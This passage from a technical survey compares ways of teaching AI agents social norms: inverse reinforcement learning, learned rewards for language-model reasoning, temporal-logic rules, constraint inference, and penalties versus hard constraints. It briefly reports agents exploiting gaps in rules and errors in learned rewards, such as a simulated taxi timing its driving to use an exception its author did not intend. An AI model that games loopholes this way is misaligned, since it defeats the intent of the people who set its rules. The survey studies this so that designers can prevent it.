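One of Islam's extensions does learn a reward, using records of unsuccessful cases as negative examples. On one hospital's sepsis data, leaving out these examples reduced the overlap between the policy's treatment decisions and the clinicians' from 0.794 to 0.540. On the tutoring data, the change was only from 0.633 to 0.623. A project without a learner that experiments could likewise use recordings of real trespassers in place of the learner's own violations, provided that someone who knows the norm labels them.

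### Text as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics add that token to the text. Until a user or another program replies, these dynamics are known and deterministic, so AIRL avoids the difficulties it has with random dynamics.

Two other parts of the theory do not hold for language models. The state contains every earlier action, so restricting the reward to states no longer separates it from actions. The dynamics are also not decomposable. Each text has one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so two texts are linked only if they differ only in that token. As a result, behaviour shows how the total rewards of complete answers to a prompt compare, but not how each total is divided among the tokens. A three-token answer with a total reward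 of 3 could receive 1 for each token, or 3 for the last token and 0 for the others.

### Rewards from expert reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents R-AIRL, the closest adaptation of AIRL to text. A classifier gives each token a probability D of belonging to good reasoning, and the reward is AIRL's log-odds, log D − log(1 − D). But the classifier doesn't include the policy's probability of the token, so AIRL's results about recovering a reward do not apply.

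R-AIRL also changes how the classifier's training texts are labelled. If all expert text is positive and all the model's text is negative, the classifier can succeed by recognising the expert's style. R-AIRL therefore also labels the model's text as positive when its final answer matches the expert's. The negatives are the model's other texts and expert texts with deliberately inserted errors. In an experiment on school mathematics with a small model, labelling matching answers as positive raised accuracy from 31% to 56%. This is hard to apply to norms, because a polite refusal or a discreet reply has no final answer to match.

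Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) describe RARO, which is closer to GAIL, in *Escaping the Verifier*. One language model both writes answers and acts as critic. The critic reads an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks out which is the expert's or declares a tie. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess when the two answers are equally good, and its guesses would make training unstable.

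The table compares both methods with ordinary fine-tuning on the expert texts and with reinforcement learning that has access to the correct answers. The figures for R-AIRL use a single score at the end of each text.

| Method and task | Model size (parameters) | Fine-tuning | Learned reward | Correct answers as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL, school mathematics | 7 billion | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
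| R-AIRL, mixed academic subjects | 7 billion | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| R-AIRL, medicine | 7 billion | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| RARO, number puzzle | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| RARO, advanced mathematics | 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| RARO, poems preferred to the expert's | 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not applicable |

Both methods can provide much of the benefit of an answer checker without needing one, at least with small models. R-AIRL was less reliable when it scored every token. Scoring this way reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics to 38.4%, well below its accuracy with fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to classification errors on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy.

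R-AIRL's reward remained useful after training. Using it to choose the best of 16 answers improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings, and rewards learned on other datasets or with other models also helped. This is a milder test than re-optimisation, because 16 ordinary answers rarely include one that exploits an error in the reward. The token scores also located inserted errors in the right stretch of text up to 86.1% of the time, compared with 56% by chance, although these errors were of the same kinds as those inserted during training.

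Learning a reward may not require a discriminator. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, the approach behind IQ-Learn. A fine-tuned model therefore already contains a reward for each token. They extract this reward, measure it relative to a baseline, and use it to make the model better at following instructions.

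Of these tasks, writing poems is the most like following a norm, because it has no list of correct answers. But the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, assessed the poems' literary quality and whether they fitted the prompt, and did not count norm violations. Researchers could directly test whether these methods can learn a norm by using the NormGym benchmark, which counts violations. They would train a reward on records of the benchmark's compliant agents, train a new model on that reward, and count the new model's violations.

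## Choosing between a learned reward, explicit rules and constraints

AIRL stores a norm in the weights of a neural network, mixed with the demonstrators' other goals. A designer could instead write the norm as a rule that people can read, and could enforce it as a limit the agent may not exceed. These choices are separate, because a designer can enforce a written rule with a penalty or turn a learned penalty into a strict prohibition.

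### The case against rewards as norms

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that IRL alone cannot teach an agent to behave ethically. Part of their argument concerns norms that depend on the order of events. Their example has three states, which we can picture as a street, a gate and a house that a courier moves between. A courier who reaches the gate from the street must go on to the house, and one who arrives from the house must go back to the street. But if the state contains only the courier's position, any reward on single transitions has an optimal policy that makes the same choice at the gate every time.

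Such a policy breaks the norms more than half the time, not half the time as Arnold and colleagues conclude. A courier who always goes on to the house will, after the first visit, always arrive at the gate from the house, so every later choice is wrong. The best available policy is to toss a coin at the gate, which is wrong half the time.

Adding the courier's previous position to the state solves this case. Arnold and colleagues reply that a state that covers every conceivable norm would have to contain the agent's whole history. No state would then occur twice, so IRL would have nothing to generalise from. If the state contains only part of the history, something other than IRL has to determine which part matters.

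They also argue that people expect more than the right behavior from anyone who follows a norm. People judge an action by its intention, the reasons for it, the norms that apply, and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Calling a nurse and holding a patient's hand look different but may follow the same norm. A robot standing in a queue may have to explain that it wants a ticket, or how queues work, and a learned preference for standing there provides neither explanation. People can also discuss and correct a stated rule, whereas an error in a learned reward is hard to find.

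The point about other circumstances is weaker than the rest, because a designer can use a reward to make some predictions about them. For example, the designer can block the top row of the garden grid, train a new agent and see where it goes. This shows what the agent would do but doesn't give a neighbour the reason.

Arnold and colleagues also object that IRL copies bad behaviour. In their simulated shop, an item costs 30 and is worth 60, and a thief who gets caught pays 100. Stealing is therefore more profitable than buying when the risk of getting caught is below 30%, and an agent that learns from rational thieves learns to steal. They acknowledge that this problem affects any method that learns morality by observation.

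### A test with a care robot

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tests the technical objection with a robot that must care for a person if and only if the person's last signal gave consent. At each step, the person gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. Each of the six states consists of the current signal, if any, and whether the robot gave care on the previous step. In each of 500 trials, a standard IRL algorithm (not AIRL) learned from 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each. In every trial, the resulting robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps.

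Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this to missing memory, because the state doesn't include the person's last signal. But the state does include the robot's last action, so a robot can comply perfectly by obeying each signal and otherwise repeating its last action. A reward of 1 for each of those choices would make this policy optimal. The algorithm couldn't find such a reward because it had one feature for each state and none for actions. The next signal doesn't depend on the current state, so under any state-only reward the same action is best in all six states. A robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time.

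The experiment therefore shows a weakness of state-only rewards, including those learned by AIRL's state-only version. The memory objection still holds in general, because if the state left out the robot's last action, no reward on the remaining state could produce compliance.

Kasenberg and colleagues instead favour norm inference, which searches for a formula that explains the behaviour. The formulas are written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to true-or-false statements, as in "always not in the garden". The method converts each formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the history step by step, and adds the automaton's state to the agent's. For "stay away from the gate until you have rung the bell", the automaton only has to track whether the bell has rung. The designer doesn't have to decide in advance which parts of the history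 to keep.

To score a formula, the method finds the smallest number of steps, with later steps counting for less, that must be deleted from the record for the rest to satisfy the formula. It gives better scores to short formulas that demonstrators violate much less than a random agent does. In the garden grid with the extra yard and the locked shed, "Never enter the shed" gets no credit because a random walker can't get in either. "Never enter the yard" gets credit because a random walker often enters the yard and the neighbours never do. The score therefore distinguishes forbidden places from places that can't be entered, but not from places the neighbours simply have no reason to visit.

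Kasenberg and colleagues tested norm inference on a four-by-four grid, not on the care task, where they expected the search to take a long time. The grid's demonstrators maximised random rewards and followed no norm. In many of the 50 trials, an agent that followed the inferred formulas earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. The researchers did not run IRL on the grid, so the paper never compares the two methods on the same task.

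### What learned rewards do better

Norm inference also learns from behaviour, so the common reply to these objections, that nobody has written down most social norms, is true but not decisive. A more serious problem is that norm inference can only combine statements that someone has already defined and that the agent can recognise. For example, how close a robot can acceptably pass someone in a corridor probably depends on its speed, its angle and the width of the corridor, and few people could say exactly how. A network that receives distances or camera images can learn a penalty that rises gradually as the robot approaches, without anyone naming the relevant information, as long as the input contains it.

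Kasenberg and colleagues concede that an agent may be unable to get the right statements from its sensors. They reply that IRL tends to depend on chosen features too, and that networks could learn the statements, although the result might be harder to interpret. They also accept that a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, could give IRL the memory it lacks. A better network can therefore address much of the technical objection to AIRL, but the demand for reasons is harder to meet because people would still have no rule to discuss.

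### Weighing one formula against another

Formulas can conflict, so an agent also needs to know how much each one matters. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, estimate this from a demonstrator's behaviour. Their algorithm takes a list of formulas and looks for weights under which an agent that minimises its total weighted violations would behave as the demonstrator did.

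They tested it on a grid much like the garden. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, should spend as much time as possible in the top left corner, and should avoid the tile between them. Moves go wrong 20% of the time. The best route depends on the weight of avoiding that tile relative to reaching the top left corner.

| Relative weight of avoiding the bad tile | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.8 | Go straight through the bad tile |
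| 1.8 to 9.5 | Go through the centre |
| 9.5 to 14 | Keep to the right-hand edge |
| Above 14 | Give up on the good tile |

Given ten demonstrations of ten steps each, the algorithm reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly in three of these four cases and gave two decoy norms little or no weight. The learned weights were less accurate. The algorithm assigned 0.67 and 0.33 to two norms whose true weights were both 0.5, because both pairs of weights lead to the same behaviour. A norm's strength is therefore still hard to learn from behaviour, even when the norm is written as a readable formula. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes the algorithm impractical for real systems.

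### Inferring constraints

A project with a known task reward can learn the norm separately. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) give each transition a cost as well as a reward. A hard constraint forbids the agent from incurring any cost, while a soft constraint subtracts the cost from the reward as a penalty. Their method uses maximum entropy IRL to find the reward that best explains the demonstrations, then subtracts this reward from the known task reward to get the penalty. It generalises Scobee and Sastry's method, which finds only hard constraints in deterministic environments.

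In simulated grids where one move in ten failed, the method almost never inferred a false constraint, even with few demonstrations. Glazier and colleagues counted a constraint as false only when its estimated probability exceeded the true one by a set margin. They did not count missed constraints, because demonstrations contain little information about tiles far from any sensible route. The penalties also transferred to 50 new grids with different layouts, where agents that started with penalties learned elsewhere scored higher and learned faster than agents that started from scratch.

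Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025), derive constraints directly from demonstrations. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a state, their method treats that action as obligatory. If demonstrators differ, it treats each of their actions as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden. The agent then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions.

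In a simulated supermarket, the agent had to fetch a shopping basket while following norms such as not bumping into shelves or other shoppers. Of the 349 states in which it had to act, 278 had only one allowed action. The agent completed the task almost every time from the start of training, while an unconstrained learner needed about 1,500 episodes to do the same. Scheutz and Little also report that their agent never violated a norm, but this follows from the design, because the demonstrators were compliant, the world was deterministic and the agent could only do what the demonstrators had done.

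They also ran maximum entropy IRL on the basket task, which took about 50 hours. That is surprisingly long for 437 states and may reflect the implementation. As they describe it, the recovered reward had a large value for reaching the basket and a small negative value for each step. They mention no penalty for violations, so the reward apparently captured the task but not the norms.

The weakness of Scheutz and Little's method is that it turns every shared habit into an obligation. In the garden grid, going up from the start tile would be compulsory because all ten neighbours did it, and if the top row were blocked, the agent would have no allowed move that helps. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* makes a similar criticism, using the example of people taking the lift to the tenth floor because it is convenient, not because it is a norm. Scheutz and Little acknowledge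 the problem. They also extract more general obligations by comparing what changed at places that all demonstrators visited. Two shopping trips yielded the obligations to get a basket, pick up food, pay and leave.

### Learning rules in readable form

Inductive logic programming searches for general rules that cover a set of examples. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) combined inductive logic programming with IRL to extract a compact set of rules from recorded trajectories. They tested the method on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a traffic simulator. A reinforcement learning agent then used the rules to prevent violations during and after training.

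Strict rules leave no room for exceptions that the designer discovers later. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, therefore enforce learned rules through penalties. Their system repeats four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Find an action that the agent considers best but no expert ever took, and mark it as invalid.
3. Generalise the invalid examples into a rule, such as "do not drive off the road".
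4. Add a penalty for breaking the rule, with larger penalties for newer rules.

A person can reject a proposed rule or suggest an exception at any point. In the traffic simulator, the system learned to stay on the road and to wait at red lights. Deane and Ray then added demonstrations on a larger map with a pothole in the road. The system learned a new rule against driving into the pothole, and the car left the road briefly to get round it. The car would have been stuck if the rule to stay on the road had been strict.

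The case study reports no violation counts, so it shows only that the mechanism can work. Two features of the mechanism need care. The second step treats whatever experts never did as wrong, as AIRL's discriminator does. Newer rules also carry larger penalties, so the order in which the system happens to learn two rules can determine which one prevails.

Bayesian inference suits situations with few observations and a list of plausible rules. Suppose an observer initially gives the garden a 5% chance of being forbidden. In the earlier example with the yard, each walk round the garden was 4.7 times as likely if the garden was forbidden. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 4.7 for every such walk, so four walks raise the probability to 96%. For the yard the factor is 1.14, so four walks raise the probability from 5% to 8%.

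Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan update each candidate rule in this way, as if it were the only norm. This keeps the calculation manageable, but overlapping rules gain probability together, which is one reason their learner accepted so many false norms. If people clean the river whenever it is 30% dirty, a rule to clean it at 40% also fits their behavior. In another experiment, three agents started with no norms, and each assumed that the others were following some. They came to share a set of norms, many of which served no purpose. Robots that learn norms from one another could likewise settle on rules that no person holds.

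### Stating the rules and learning to follow them

If people can state the norm, the agent only has to learn how to comply. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* presents a pipeline in which the designer writes the norms and each stakeholder supplies arguments about when they apply. For a robot taxi, one norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis are an exception, and the police argue that the exception lapses if a parking space is nearby. After each action, a program works out which norms still apply and sends the agent a signal of −1 for each violation. A separate algorithm can learn the exceptions from data, but someone has to supply the norm.

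The agent estimates the future task reward and the future violations that would follow each action. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those with the fewest expected violations. An alternative design uses a filter that checks each action separately and blocks forbidden ones. But a filter may allow a legal action that makes a later violation unavoidable, while an agent that predicts its future violations can avoid that action.

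On a ten-by-ten grid, the trained taxi committed no violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. Unlike Scheutz and Little's agent, it did commit violations while learning. In a variant without time pressure, the taxi waited until evening, when an exception let it drive fast. That breaks no rule, but it is hardly what the exception's author would have intended. An agent can exploit gaps in explicit rules much as it can exploit errors in a learned reward.

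### Penalties and constraints

The same thesis gives figures for one of the taxi's decisions, which show how a penalty differs from a constraint. A customer is waiting and a parking space is nearby. Stopping on the road and driving at 70 km/h each count as one violation. The last three columns below subtract a penalty for each violation from the task reward, and the final column uses doubled task rewards.

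| Action | Task reward | Violations | Total with penalty 30 | Total with penalty 50 | Penalty 50, task rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 | **70** | 50 | **150** |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 | 60 | **60** | 120 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 | 50 | 30 | 110 |

With a penalty of 30, the taxi stops illegally. With a penalty of 50, it drives on at 50 km/h, but stops illegally if the task becomes twice as valuable. A large enough task reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. An agent that puts minimising violations before earning reward drives at 50 km/h in all three cases, because no amount of reward can make up for a violation.

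It is easy to overlook that the reward for a task can outweigh a penalty that looks large. The unconstrained learner in Scheutz and Little's supermarket lost 50 points for each violation and gained 1,000 for reaching the basket. If there had been no compliant way to get there, the learner would still have come out ahead with up to 19 violations, ignoring discounting and step penalties.

A strict constraint can make an agent comply when it shouldn't. If someone collapses in the private garden, the agent stays outside unless the designer has written an exception for emergencies. When the dynamics are random, complete compliance may also be impossible. Putting the avoidance of violations before every other goal is like giving the norm an unlimited weight, and in Kasenberg and Scheutz's grid any weight above 14 made the agent abandon its goal to avoid the risk of slipping onto the bad tile.

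The "Pinocchio" thesis adds a tolerance to its rule, so the agent can also choose actions slightly less compliant than the most compliant one. With a tolerance of one violation, the taxi cut across a pavement to save time. The tolerance applies separately to each decision, so small violations could add up over a journey. A budget for the whole journey avoids this, but the agent must then track how much it has used.

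### Matching the approach to the norm

| Feature of the norm | Approach it favours |
|---|---|
| People can state it and sensors can detect violations | A stated rule, with no demonstrations needed |
| It depends on the order of events | A temporal-logic formula, or a reward whose state includes the relevant history |
| It is a matter of degree, or hard to put into words | A learned reward such as AIRL's |
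| Nobody has stated it, but the task reward is known | Constraint inference |
| It is one of a list of plausible rules, and observations are few | Bayesian inference |
| It has exceptions that people will discover over time | Readable rules that newer ones can override |
| It must never give way to the task | A constraint, with any emergencies written in as exceptions |
| It should sometimes give way | A penalty, with a size that the affected people have agreed |
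| The agent must justify its behaviour | An explicit rule, whether stated or learned |

AIRL's learned reward is poorly suited to enforcing strict norms on its own, because compliant demonstrations don't determine how large the penalty for a violation should be. It is safer to treat states with low learned rewards as candidates for prohibition, ask people which ones are forbidden, and enforce constraints only on those.

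Many projects will need more than one approach. Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the agent maximises its reward only over the actions that best satisfy the stated norms. AIRL could supply part of that reward. For example, a stated norm would keep a delivery robot out of private gardens however urgent the parcel, while the robot would learn from demonstrations how much room to leave when passing someone on the path.
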